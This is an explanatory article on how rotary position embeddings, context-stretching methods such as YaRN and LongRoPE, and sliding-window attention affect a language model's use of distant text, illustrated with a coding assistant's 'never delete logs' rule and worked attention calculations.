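# Rotary position embeddings and sliding-window attention: their effect on distant context

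## How a transformer reads text and why it needs positions

Many current language models use rotary position embeddings, which encode how far apart two words are, and sliding-window attention, which restricts most layers to recent words to save memory and computation. Both are suspected causes when a model loses track of a fact, an instruction or a safety rule far back in its input. It is hard to tell how much they contribute, because long inputs also contain more text competing for the model's attention, may differ from anything in its training data, and sometimes have text cut.

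A coding assistant might have the rule "never delete logs" in its system prompt, the block of instructions at the start of the model's input. The assistant works for several hours, reading files, running commands and collecting error messages. This adds 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words, the units of text a model reads) after the rule. Then the disk fills up, and the model is about to write a command to free some space. The rule is still in the input, since many leading models accept about 256,000 tokens or more at once, according to *You don't need long context* (2026). To follow it, the model has to use text from 100,000 tokens earlier when it writes the command.

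Nearly all language models are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds its result to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a channel between layers, where one layer's output stays unless a later layer removes it. The model uses the residual stream at the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

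Within a layer, a feed-forward network processes each token separately, so only attention can carry information from the rule to the command. A layer has several attention heads, which are calculations that run in parallel. Elhage and colleagues describe each head as reading from one token's residual stream and writing to another's. Without attention, the model could predict the next token only from the current one. It could learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but not much more.

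So the rule can affect the command only through attention heads. A head at the end of the text may attend to the rule directly. Information from the rule may also reach a token in the middle of the text in a lower layer, and then pass from that token to a later one in a higher layer. Or the assistant may have written "I must keep the logs" at token 90,000, in which case the command can depend on that sentence and the original rule matters less.

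### One attention calculation

For each token, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices and obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query of the current token with the keys of the available tokens to decide how much to take from each. The values are what it takes. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues, with Q, K and V for the stacked queries, keys and values and d for the length of a key:

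Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Suppose the whole text is "never delete logs", with one token per word, and each vector has only two numbers. The query at "logs" is (1, 0). The keys and values below are hand-picked, but in a real model they result from training.

| Token | Key | Value | Query · key | Score (÷ √2) | e^score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.414 | 4.11 | 0.576 |
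| delete | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.140 |
| logs | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.707 | 2.03 | 0.284 |

The attention score measures the match between query and key. The softmax turns scores into attention weights by raising e to each score and dividing by the total, here 7.14. The head then uses these weights to sum the values, 0.576 × (1, 0) + 0.140 × (0, 1) + 0.284 × (1, 1) = (0.86, 0.42), multiplies the result by one more matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at "logs". More than half of the weight went to "never", so the stream at "logs" now contains some information about the prohibition. The weights always sum to one, so each additional token in the text leaves less weight for the others, an effect known as dilution.

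During training the model receives the whole text, so it could copy the next token instead of predicting it. A causal mask prevents this by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into zero weights. In the example, "never" attends only to itself, "delete" attends to "never" and itself, and "logs" attends to all three tokens.

Because of the mask, later tokens cannot change the keys and values of an earlier token. The model can therefore compute them once and store them in the KV cache. For each new token, a head computes one query, one key and one value, and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache. When a later token attends to the rule about logs, the head uses a new query but the same keys and values that the model computed when it first read the system prompt, before the disk was full.

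The cache grows with every token. The part of the original transformer that produces the translation had six layers of eight heads, with 64 numbers in each key and 64 in each value. That is 6,144 numbers per token, or 614 million for a text of 100,000 tokens. Current models are far larger, and windowed layers exist to keep the cache smaller. Vaswani and colleagues had already suggested limiting attention to a neighbourhood of r tokens. They noted that information would then need on the order of n/r steps to cross a text of n tokens, whereas full attention needs one.

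### What happens to word order

Nothing in the table depends on position. Swapping the first two words, to give "delete never logs", doesn't change the keys that the query at "logs" is compared with, so the weights and the result, (0.86, 0.42), stay the same.

Without a mask, the same holds for every token in every layer. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves that shuffling the input of an unmasked transformer with no positional signal shuffles the outputs in the same way and leaves them otherwise unchanged. The proof goes layer by layer, since each layer preserves this symmetry.

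The causal mask breaks the symmetry, as *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proved. In "never delete logs", the token "delete" can attend to "never", but in "delete never logs" it can attend only to itself. The residual stream at "delete" therefore differs between the two orders after one layer, and the head at "logs" can pick up that difference in the second. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) makes the same point with the sentence "man ate dog". Researchers use the name NoPE, for "no position encoding", for attention that gets its order from the causal mask alone.

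Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, tested how well this works. They measured perplexity, the standard score for next-token prediction, which is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 13 means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 13 equally likely tokens. Their model with 1.3 billion parameters reached 13.10 without position encoding and 13.05 with a learned one. They also tested models without the mask, which fill in blanks using the text on both sides. These models scored about 4 with position encodings and 147 without them.

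The model without position encodings did use token order. When Haviv and colleagues shuffled the text before a given token, the average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. They also trained small classifiers to predict a token's position from its vector. At the first layer, the classifiers did no better than chance, but by the middle layers they did about as well as on the model with learned positions. They were more accurate near the start of the text than further on.

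*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) gives a construction that suggests why. In it, an attention head gives every available token the same score, and the value is 1 for the marker that opens the text and 0 for every other token. At position t, each attention weight is 1/t, so the head outputs 1/t, which a feed-forward network can turn into a position. Later layers can then subtract two positions to get a distance. The proof shows that suitable model weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them. However, the attention patterns of the paper's trained NoPE models most resembled those of a model with an explicit encoding of distance.

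1/t flattens quickly, which is a problem for distant text. Positions 4 and 5 give 0.25 and 0.20, but the values for positions 100,000 and 100,001 differ by one part in 100,000, too small a difference for the 16-bit numbers common in these models to represent. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) also describes this signal as weaker than learned position vectors.

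The mask has a similar effect in models that do have a position encoding. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) examined three families of models with rotary embeddings, which are designed to encode only distances. The models still showed traces of absolute position, partly because the softmax at the start of a text divides by a sum of very few terms. Little of this effect remained after roughly the first 25 tokens. The texts were only 256 tokens long, but the mathematics gives no reason to expect the mask's contribution to return at later positions.

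NoPE models may get position information from more than a count of preceding tokens. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) finds it in the similarity between neighbouring tokens' vectors, even in networks with random weights. In models that mix NoPE layers with windowed ones, *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) finds that a preference for recent tokens passes from the windowed layers to the NoPE layers. Such mixtures are in use. The survey by Li (2026), *Position Encoding in Transformers*, lists Kimi K3, which was trained on texts of up to a million tokens. Its attention layers have no explicit encoding, and its recurrent layers supply the order.

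Most designers have preferred to supply position information explicitly. Vaswani and colleagues added a vector to each token before the first layer, made of sines and cosines of the token's position with wavelengths from about 6 to about 63,000 tokens. Models such as GPT-3 instead learned one vector for each position up to a maximum, so they have no vectors for later positions. Both are absolute encodings, which mark a token's place in the sequence, such as 137, and require the model to compute the distances between tokens.

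ALiBi ("attention with linear biases") drops these vectors and adjusts the attention scores instead. In *Train Short, Test Long* (2021), Press, Smith and Lewis subtract from each score a penalty equal to the distance between the two tokens times a fixed slope. With eight heads, the slopes run from 1/2 down to 1/256. For a token ten positions back, the head with the steepest slope subtracts 5, which makes the token's weight about 150 times smaller than that of an equally good match at distance zero. At a distance of 100,000 tokens, even the head with the gentlest slope subtracts 390, which reduces the weight by a factor of roughly 10 to the power 170. No head could directly reach the rule about logs unless the rule's content score were enormous. Rotary embeddings, which most open models now use, rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position and impose no such penalty.

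### Three lengths and two measures

A model's stated context of 128,000 tokens can refer to its context window, training length or effective length. The context window, which companies advertise, is the most tokens a model accepts at once. A provider may set it lower than the model allows, to save memory. The training length is the length of the texts the model learned from, and it can be much shorter than the context window. Li gives the example of Qwen3, which handles 32,000 tokens natively and reaches 131,000 with an adjustment to its rotary embeddings. The effective length is the longest context at which the model still performs well. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites a finding that Llama 3.1 70B, after training at up to 128,000 tokens, made effective use of about 64,000. A model's effective length varies with the task and with how large a drop in performance the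 tester tolerates.

A model can perform much worse on texts longer than those it was trained on. Press and colleagues trained a model with sine and cosine vectors on texts of 3,072 tokens. Its perplexity was 18.7 at that length, 28.6 at 4,072 tokens and 231 at 16,072, even though the formula for the vectors works at any position and its inventors had hoped it would carry over to longer texts. With ALiBi, the same model's perplexity went from 17.6 to 17.2.

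Press and colleagues traced this gain to the way testers usually cut a long document into pieces. The first tokens of each piece are hard to predict because they have hardly any text before them, and longer pieces mean fewer such tokens. When the researchers gave every prediction as much preceding text as the setting allowed, the gain vanished: an ALiBi model with a training length of 512 scored 17.98 at that length and 18.3 at 3,072. Its predictions held up with the extra text, but it may not have used that text.

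Perplexity can also hide a model's failure to follow a rule, because it averages over all tokens and only a few may depend on that rule. Suppose that only ten tokens in 100,000 depend on the instruction about logs, and that a model which has lost the instruction gives each of them a probability of 1% instead of 90%. Its perplexity over the whole text rises only from 13.000 to 13.006, even though an operator would care a great deal about those ten tokens.

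The needle test directly measures whether a model can retrieve distant text. Testers hide a short fact in long filler text and ask the model for it, varying the length of the filler and the depth of the fact. Success shows that some path from the fact to the answer works at that distance. But the question directs the model to the fact, whereas nobody mentions the log rule when the disk fills up. A model can also find a passage and still use it poorly. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that accuracy fell as the input grew in tests of five models on mathematics, question answering and code, even where a model could recite all the relevant text word for word.

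## How rotary embeddings work and how they are stretched to longer texts

Rotary embeddings (RoPE), introduced in 2021, were designed to make the attention score between a query at position m and a key at position n depend only on the content of the two tokens and the distance m − n. RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, without adding anything to the residual stream. The original transformer instead adds position vectors to the token vectors, which doesn't achieve this goal because the dot product also contains terms that mix content with absolute position.

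Take a head whose queries and keys have only two numbers, so that each is an arrow in a plane. RoPE rotates the query q by mθ and the key k by nθ, where θ is a fixed angle per token. With R(φ) for the matrix that rotates an arrow by φ, the dot product becomes:

(R(mθ) q) · (R(nθ) k) = qᵀ R(mθ)ᵀ R(nθ) k = qᵀ R((n − m)θ) k

The last step works because transposing a rotation reverses it. Turning back by mθ and forward by nθ is the same as one turn by (n − m)θ, so the absolute positions drop out. Written out in coordinates, the dot product is:

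(q₁k₁ + q₂k₂) cos((m − n)θ) + (q₁k₂ − q₂k₁) sin((m − n)θ)

The brackets contain only content, and the cosine and sine contain only distance.

In the earlier example "never delete logs", the query at "logs" was (1, 0) and the key at "never" was (2, 0), and swapping the first two words changed nothing. Suppose θ is 30° and the words are at positions 1, 2 and 3. The query turns by 90° and becomes (0, 1), and the key at "never" turns by 30° and becomes (1.73, 1). Their dot product falls from 2 to 1. At positions 101 to 103, the query becomes (−0.87, −0.5) and the key (−1.73, 1), and the dot product is again 1. Word order now matters. The weight on "never" is 0.37 in "never delete logs" and 0.47 in "delete never logs", where "never" is one token closer to "logs".

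The score can be highest at a distance other than zero. The key at "delete" was (0, 1), at right angles to the query, so their dot product is 0 at distance zero and rises to 0.5, 0.87 and 1 at distances of one, two and three tokens. A head can therefore learn to favour a particular distance through the directions of its queries and keys.

### Fast and slow pairs

A single pair of coordinates can't encode distance in a long text. At 30° per token, a key twelve tokens back has the same score as it would at distance zero. Real heads have more coordinates, often 128, and RoPE splits them into pairs that rotate at different speeds. The score is the sum over all pairs. For a head with d coordinates and a base b, pair number i rotates per token by

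θᵢ = b^(−2i/d) radians, for i = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1

and completes a full turn every 2π/θᵢ tokens, its period. The usual base was 10,000 for several years, and many later models use 500,000 or more. With 128 coordinates, the 64 pairs spread out as follows.

| Pair | Period at base 10,000 (tokens) | Period at base 500,000 (tokens) | Turns in 32,768 tokens at base 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fastest) | 6.3 | 6.3 | 5,215 |
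| 16 | 63 | 167 | 196 |
| 32 | 628 | 4,443 | 7.4 |
| 48 | 6,283 | 118,000 | 0.28 |
| 63 (slowest) | 54,000 | 2.6 million | 0.01 |

*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) gives the figures of 5,215 turns and 0.01 turns, using Llama 3's settings as an example. Moving one token along the text turns the fastest pair by 57° and the slowest by about 1/7,000 of a degree. Fast pairs can therefore separate neighbouring tokens, while slow pairs turn by almost the same angle whether a token is 1,000 or 1,001 places back.

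The slow pairs matter most for the rule about logs, which is 100,000 tokens before the command. At base 500,000, the slowest pair turns only 14° over that distance, so two aligned arrows keep 97% of their match. At base 10,000, it makes nearly two full turns. Each pair's contribution rises and falls as the distance grows, so, as Li points out, RoPE doesn't guarantee that a more distant token gets a lower score.

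RoPE does not rotate the values, so a token's position affects how much weight a head gives it but has no direct effect on the content the head reads from it. Models usually store keys in the KV cache after rotation, which is convenient as long as the angles stay fixed but causes problems for some of the methods below.

### Why longer texts break a trained model

Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, found that a model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens does not cope with longer ones, even though only distance enters the score. The perplexity of LLaMA 7B on books was 7.2 at 2,048 tokens and above 1,000 at 4,096, about as bad as an untrained model. The model also failed to use nearby text. They describe questions at position 3,000 that it could not answer even with the evidence only 100 tokens earlier, at position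 2,900.

The usual explanation is that slow pairs reach angles that never occurred in training. Llama 2 was trained on texts of 4,096 tokens with a base of 10,000. Over that length its slowest pair turns by 27°, so training adjusted the queries and keys to work at angles between 0° and 27°. In a text of 8,192 tokens the same pair reaches 54°. The fastest pair avoids this problem because it makes about 650 full turns in every full-length training text, so every angle occurred many times in training.

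Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Real* that if a pair stays within a quarter turn throughout training, its cosine and sine are never negative. Past a quarter turn, the cosine becomes negative, so a query-key product that had always raised the score begins to lower it.

Unseen angles at long distances can also disrupt how a model uses nearby text. Chen and colleagues treated the score as a curve over distance, built from the cosines and sines of 64 pairs, and fitted such curves to random points between 0 and 2,048. The fitted curves stayed roughly between −1 and 1 in that range but could exceed 8,000 beyond it. Because attention weights sum to one, a few distant tokens with such high scores would take nearly all the weight from the evidence 100 tokens back. The curves were fitted to random points, not derived from LLaMA's own queries and keys, so they show that such scores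 are possible but not how often they occur.

The critical dimension separates the pairs that complete a full turn within the training length L from those that don't. It is the number of the first pair whose period is longer than L:

critical pair = ⌈(d/2) · log_b(L / 2π)⌉

Some papers count single coordinates instead of pairs, which doubles this number. For Llama 2 the formula gives pair 46, or coordinate 92 of 128, so the last 18 of its 64 pairs never completed a turn in training. A larger base lowers the critical dimension. Llama 3 8B, with a base of 500,000 and an original training length of 8,192 tokens, has its critical dimension at pair 35, which leaves 29 pairs with incomplete turns. With a base of 10,000 and the same training length, 14 pairs would have incomplete turns.

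In practice the boundary seems to lie even lower. In *LongRoPE2*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for the split that worked best in longer texts and found pair 30 for Llama 3 8B, and pair 25 for Phi-3 mini, where the formula gives 31. They suspect that slow pairs get too little training even on the angles they do reach, because few texts contain a word that depends on another one 2,000 tokens earlier. If they are right, a model's weakness at long distances comes partly from training texts that rarely required it to use such distant context.

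### Interpolation and larger bases

Training on longer texts without changing the angles works badly. Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B for 10,000 steps on texts of 8,192 tokens, and the distance at which it could find a hidden five-digit number grew from 2,048 to only 2,560 tokens. All the remedies therefore slow the rotation. When a model is stretched from length L to length L′ = sL, a pair that never completed a turn in training needs to rotate about s times more slowly to stay within the angles covered in training. The methods differ mainly in how they treat the faster pairs.

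Position interpolation slows every pair by the same factor. It replaces position m with m/s before the rotation, so with s = 4 the token at position 8,000 gets the angles that position 2,000 had before. No angle is then larger than those in training. Chen and colleagues, who proposed the method, also derived an upper limit on how far scores can stray, which is about 600 times smaller for positions between known ones than for positions beyond the known range. After 200 steps of further training, their models found the hidden number anywhere in the new window, up to 32,768 tokens. But interpolation also slows the fast pairs. With s = 4, moving one token along the text turns the fastest pair by 14° instead of 57°, which makes it harder for a head to tell neighbouring tokens apart.

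NTK-aware scaling avoids this by raising the base. A Reddit user, bloc97, proposed it in 2023, and Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, wrote it up. The name refers to the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how networks learn, which suggests that a network needs fast-varying inputs in order to learn fine distinctions. The new base is

b′ = b · s^(d/(d − 2))

which leaves the fastest pair unchanged and slows the slowest by exactly s. For s = 4 and d = 128, a base of 10,000 becomes about 40,900. The pairs in between slow down by less than s, including some beyond the critical dimension, and these still reach unseen angles. Peng and colleagues report that the method beats interpolation on a model without further training and does worse after it, and that users have to set s higher than the stretch they actually want.

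A later variant picks the base so that the pair at the critical dimension, and not only the slowest pair, slows down by s:

b′ = b^(log(L′/2π) / log(L/2π))

For Llama 2, this gives a base of about 192,000 when extending the context from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, and about 1.4 million when extending it to 131,072. The slowest pairs then rotate more slowly by a factor much larger than s, which keeps their angles well within the range seen in training but makes them even less sensitive to distance.

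Developers usually raise the base and then continue training on longer texts. According to the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), the model's base was raised from 50,000 to 1,000,000 when its training texts grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The training stage on longer texts took about 9% of all training steps, and half of its data was still shorter than 4,096 tokens. Code Llama reached about 100,000 tokens with a base of 1,000,000.

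*Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) derives a minimum base for each context length. It finds that models below this minimum can keep a low perplexity while losing the ability to retrieve distant information, so the failure can be hard to notice.

In *Short Data, Long Context*, Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of setting the base in a 1.1-billion-parameter model, trained first at 2,048 tokens and then at 128,000. A base of 10,000 in both stages gave the worst retrieval results. At that setting even the slowest pair completes more than two rotations in 128,000 tokens, so no pair by itself identifies the distance. A base of 500,000 in both stages did better, and switching from 10,000 to 500,000 between the stages did best on average. The small base lets more pairs cover a wide range of angles in the short stage, and the large base then slows the rotation to suit the longer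 text. Every setting scored zero on the long-context tests before the second stage, so the larger base alone did not give the model long-range retrieval.

### YaRN and LongRoPE

YaRN, by Peng and colleagues, treats pairs according to the number of turns r that they complete within the original training length. For the Llama models, pairs with more than 32 turns keep their speed, those with less than one turn slow down by s, and those in between get a mixture:

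θᵢ′ = (1 − γ) · θᵢ/s + γ · θᵢ

Here γ rises in a straight line from 0 at r = 1 to 1 at r = 32. In Llama 2 this leaves 21 pairs untouched, slows 18 by the full factor and mixes 25. For a fourfold stretch of Llama 2, from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the methods slow four sample pairs by these factors:

| Pair | Turns in 4,096 tokens | Interpolation | NTK-aware | Base set from critical dimension | YaRN |
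|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fastest) | 652 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 6.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 46 (critical) | 0.87 | 4 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 4 |
| 63 (slowest) | 0.08 | 4 | 4 | 7.0 | 4 |

YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by (0.1 ln s + 1)², which is 1.30 for s = 4 and 1.63 for s = 16. This counters dilution without changing the rotation angles. It makes the softmax sharper, so strong matches keep more of their weight as the number of tokens grows. Peng and colleagues found the formula by trying many values and keeping those that gave the lowest perplexity.

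YaRN extended the context window of Llama 2 7B from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens with 600 steps of further training on pieces of 64,000 tokens. The model's perplexity on mathematical papers fell from 3.56 at 8,192 tokens to 2.37 at 131,072, although it had not trained on texts that long. A version with s = 16, which extends the window to only 65,536 tokens, had a perplexity above 10 at 131,072.

YaRN's boundaries of 1 and 32 turns came from trial and error on a few models. *LongRoPE* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead searches automatically for each pair's factor. It generates many sets of factors, keeps those that give the lowest perplexity on a few long books, varies them and repeats. It also searches for how many tokens at the start of the text should keep their original angles, since the first tokens receive unusually large attention weights. On Llama 2 7B at 16,384 tokens, without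 further training, searching only for the factors gave a perplexity of 11.3, compared with 20.5 for interpolation and 87.9 for YaRN.

Ding and colleagues then extended the window in two stages. They trained the model at 256,000 tokens, then ran a second search that stretched the window eight times further, to 2,048,000 tokens. They did not train at that length because texts that long are scarce and expensive to train on. In a simple needle test, the resulting models found a hidden number in more than 90% of trials.

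LongRoPE2 changes what the search optimises, because average perplexity hardly reflects the use of distant text. Shang and colleagues put a short fact at the start of each of ten long book extracts, asked for it at the end, and measured perplexity only on the tokens of the answer. The search produced factors slightly larger than s for the slow pairs, starting from the lower boundary at pair 30 or 25.

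They applied the method to Llama 3 8B and report an effective length of 128,000 tokens after training on 10 billion tokens. Meta's own extension of the model, Llama 3.1 8B, used 800 billion, and its scores on RULER, a set of long-context tasks, dropped sharply beyond 64,000 tokens. The same base model ended up with different effective lengths under different rotary settings, which suggests that some of the loss in Llama 3.1 comes from the rotary angles and is avoidable. But the two extensions also differed in training data and procedure, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the loss the angles caused.

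### What stretching costs on short texts

Many systems apply the developer's chosen s to every input. Even a 300-token request, which would fit easily into the original range, then gets the slowed-down angles. Peng and colleagues stretched LLaMA 7B's context sixteenfold, from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens, with 400 further training steps for each method. They then tested the models on short multiple-choice questions about science (ARC), everyday situations (HellaSwag) and academic subjects (MMLU).

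| Method | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.0 | 77.8 | 35.7 |
| Interpolation | 44.8 | 70.2 | 25.9 |
| NTK-aware | 47.4 | 73.9 | 27.7 |
| YaRN without score scaling | 48.5 | 76.6 | 32.7 |
| YaRN | 48.1 | 77.2 | 30.0 |

Guessing gives a score of 25 on MMLU, so interpolation removed nearly all of the model's measurable ability on that test. The methods that leave fast pairs unchanged reduced the score less, which is consistent with the damage coming from blurring the positions of neighbouring words. Chen and colleagues found that the loss grew with the stretch. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short paragraphs, LLaMA 7B scored 76.1 originally, 73.2 after a fourfold stretch, 69.8 after eightfold and 64.7 after sixteenfold.

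Some of this loss comes from the further training and not from the angles. With a different training set, Chen and colleagues' fourfold model scored 75.5 on BoolQ, almost as high as the original. Peng and colleagues trained on old books, which differ a good deal from the original data. They judged the loss from YaRN in Llama 2 to be minimal, although the 13B model's MMLU score fell from 55.8 to 51.9 at a 32-fold stretch. When Shang and colleagues stretched Phi-3 mini 64-fold, its MMLU score fell by 7.6 points with YaRN, 4.3 with a larger base and 3.5 with LongRoPE.

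Dynamic scaling avoids this drawback by setting s to the current length divided by L, and never below 1, so short inputs keep their original angles. But keys already in the cache were rotated with the earlier s. If the assistant with the log rule read its system prompt at s = 1 and the session has since grown to four times the training length, the keys for the rule have the wrong angles for the current query. Peng and colleagues advise storing keys unrotated and rotating them at each step, which takes extra computation. Even then, keys in the higher layers come from residual streams computed with the old angles, so the result isn't quite the same as processing the whole text again with the current s.

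LongRoPE and LongRoPE2 instead switch between sets of factors. LongRoPE uses separate factors for texts shorter than about 8,000 tokens. LongRoPE2 also trains the model on both settings at once, using the original angles for short documents and the slowed ones for long documents. Shang and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B kept over 98.5% of its short-text performance this way. A conversation that grows past the switching point has the same problem with cached keys.

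### What current models use

Gemma 3 and Qwen3 both use rotary embeddings, according to Huber and colleagues. Llama 4 Scout, which accepts up to 10 million tokens, has a base of 500,000 and combines rotary layers with NoPE layers. Raising the base between a short and a long training stage has also become routine in research. Huber and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both raised it from 10,000 to 500,000, and Liu and colleagues did so to extend models from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

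Some released models also use methods that rescale pairs individually. Shang and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 as a YaRN model, and Ding and colleagues report that the 128,000-token versions of Phi-3 use LongRoPE. Qwen3's window can be stretched fourfold, from 32,000 to 131,000 tokens. Operators who leave the stretch on for all requests get the longer window but risk worse results on short requests.

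The perplexities and short-text losses reported in 2023 and 2024 come from small models given a few hundred steps of further training, and they probably overstate the harm to models that train on hundreds of billions of tokens in the long-text stage. But rotary settings still limit more recent models. Wu and colleagues changed only the strength of the fast pairs in trained models, without further training, and accuracy on long-context tasks rose by up to 20 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 25 in Llama 3.1 8B. Those are the best results among many tasks and settings, so the typical gain is smaller.

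## How sliding-window attention works and which models use it

Rotary settings affect how well a query can match a distant key. Sliding-window attention (SWA) excludes distant keys altogether. Each token attends only to itself and the w − 1 tokens before it, where w is the window size. *You Only Cache Once* (2024) defines the window as a number that the head adds to each attention score before the softmax. For a query at position i and a key at position j, that number is

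0 if i − w < j ≤ i, and −∞ otherwise

The condition j ≤ i is the causal mask, and i − w < j restricts attention to the window, so a token outside the window gets no weight, however well its key matches the query.

In the first version of the "never delete logs" example, before any rotation, "never" received 58% of the weight at "logs". With a window of two tokens, the query at "logs" can reach only "delete" and "logs" itself, so "never" no longer contributes to the head's output. The scores of the two remaining tokens stay the same, but their weights rise to 33% and 67%, and the output changes from (0.86, 0.42) to (0.67, 1.00).

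### What a window saves

Full attention computes a score between each token and every token before it, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 131,072 tokens takes about 8.6 billion scores per head. A window of 1,024 tokens reduces this to about 134 million, 64 times fewer. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes an early open model with a window of 4,096 tokens in every layer. It reports a twofold speed-up at 16,000 tokens, close to the 2.3-fold reduction in the number of scores.

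The window also limits memory, since a layer can discard any key that no later token will use. Mistral 7B has 4,096 cache slots per layer. The token at position i goes into slot i mod 4,096 and overwrites the token from 4,096 positions earlier. Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026), in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, found that the model's cache grew to 512 MiB and stayed there up to 64,000 tokens. Full attention would have needed 8 GiB at that length.

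Most newer designs are hybrid models, which use sliding windows in some layers and full attention in the rest. The table uses the example of a 48-layer model processing a text of 131,072 tokens, where five of every six layers have a window of 1,024 tokens. It counts one entry for each token whose key and value a layer stores.

| Layers | Number of layers | Entries per layer | Total entries |
|---|---|---|---|
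| Windowed | 40 | 1,024 | 40,960 |
| Full attention | 8 | 131,072 | 1,048,576 |
| Hybrid model | 48 | | 1,089,536 |
| Same model with full attention throughout | 48 | 131,072 | 6,291,456 |

The hybrid stores about 1.09 million entries, 17% of the full-attention model's 6.29 million. The eight full-attention layers hold 96% of the hybrid's entries, so a smaller window would save almost no additional memory on long texts. Saving more would require cutting or compressing the layers that can reach distant text. The hybrid saves less on short texts. At 8,192 tokens, it stores 27% as many entries as the full-attention model.

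Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, has this layout, according to *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally* (2026). But entries can differ in size, so the number of entries is only a rough guide to memory. In the larger Gemma 4 31B, an entry in a windowed layer takes twice as many bytes as one in a full-attention layer, based on the dimensions in *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026). At 32,768 tokens, the 31B model's ten full-attention layers need 2.5 GiB and its 50 windowed layers need about 0.8 GiB.

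### How information can travel beyond the window

A token outside the window can still have an indirect effect through the tokens in between. In "never delete logs", with a window of two tokens, "delete" attends to "never" in the first layer, and "logs" can then pick up the prohibition from "delete" in the second. Each further layer lets information move one more window forward.

Jiang and colleagues multiply Mistral 7B's 32 layers by its window of 4,096 tokens to get a theoretical span of about 131,000 tokens. That is longer than the 100,000 tokens between the rule about logs and the command, but the information would need at least 25 hops to get there, each in a higher layer than the last. At each hop, an attention head would have to pick out the rule from thousands of other tokens, long before the disk filled up and the rule became relevant.

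A model can pass on usable information over a much shorter distance than its nominal reach, which shows only that a path exists. Kannekanti and colleagues hid a five-digit number in repetitive filler and asked Mistral 7B for it. The model found the number in all 72 trials where it was within 4,089 tokens of the end, and in none of the 62 trials where it was 4,098 or more tokens away. When they switched the window off in the same model, it found the number at every distance they tested in prompts of 8,000 tokens, so the mask caused the failures. The test required an exact number, so vaguer information about the distant text, such as its topic, could have reached the end of the prompt undetected.

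With the window switched off, the model did worse on longer prompts. At 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, it produced repetitive nonsense and failed to find numbers even when they were about 1,650 tokens from the end. With the window on, it still found nearby numbers. This fits the account of rotary embeddings in the previous section. A windowed layer never compares tokens further apart than its window, so its rotary angles stay within the trained range however long the text is. Kannekanti and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

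### Attention sinks

Adding a window to a model trained with full attention can make it fail completely, even at predicting ordinary text. This happens because attention weights must sum to one, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that much of this weight goes to the first few tokens of the text, regardless of their content, and named these tokens attention sinks. In all but the two lowest layers of Llama 2 7B, the token at position 4,096 often gave more than half of its attention to the first token. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the first tokens become sinks because every later token can attend to them.

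Suppose an attention sink takes 60% of a head's weight. When the window moves past it, the softmax divides by a smaller total, and every other weight grows by a factor of 2.5. A head that had little to contribute now adds 2.5 times as much irrelevant content to the residual stream, and this happens in many heads at once.

Xiao and colleagues ran Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens with only the latest 1,024 tokens in its cache. Its perplexity was 5,158. Perplexity fell to 5.40 when they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the content of those tokens hardly mattered.

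StreamingLLM, the method that Xiao and colleagues built on this finding, always keeps the first four tokens along with a window of recent ones. It numbers tokens by their place in the cache, not in the text. If the cache holds tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8, they receive positions 0 to 6, and the next token receives position 7. The cache must therefore store keys before they are rotated, as with dynamic scaling. This numbering keeps the distance between tokens from exceeding the size of the cache. With StreamingLLM, several families of models kept a stable perplexity over 4 million tokens.

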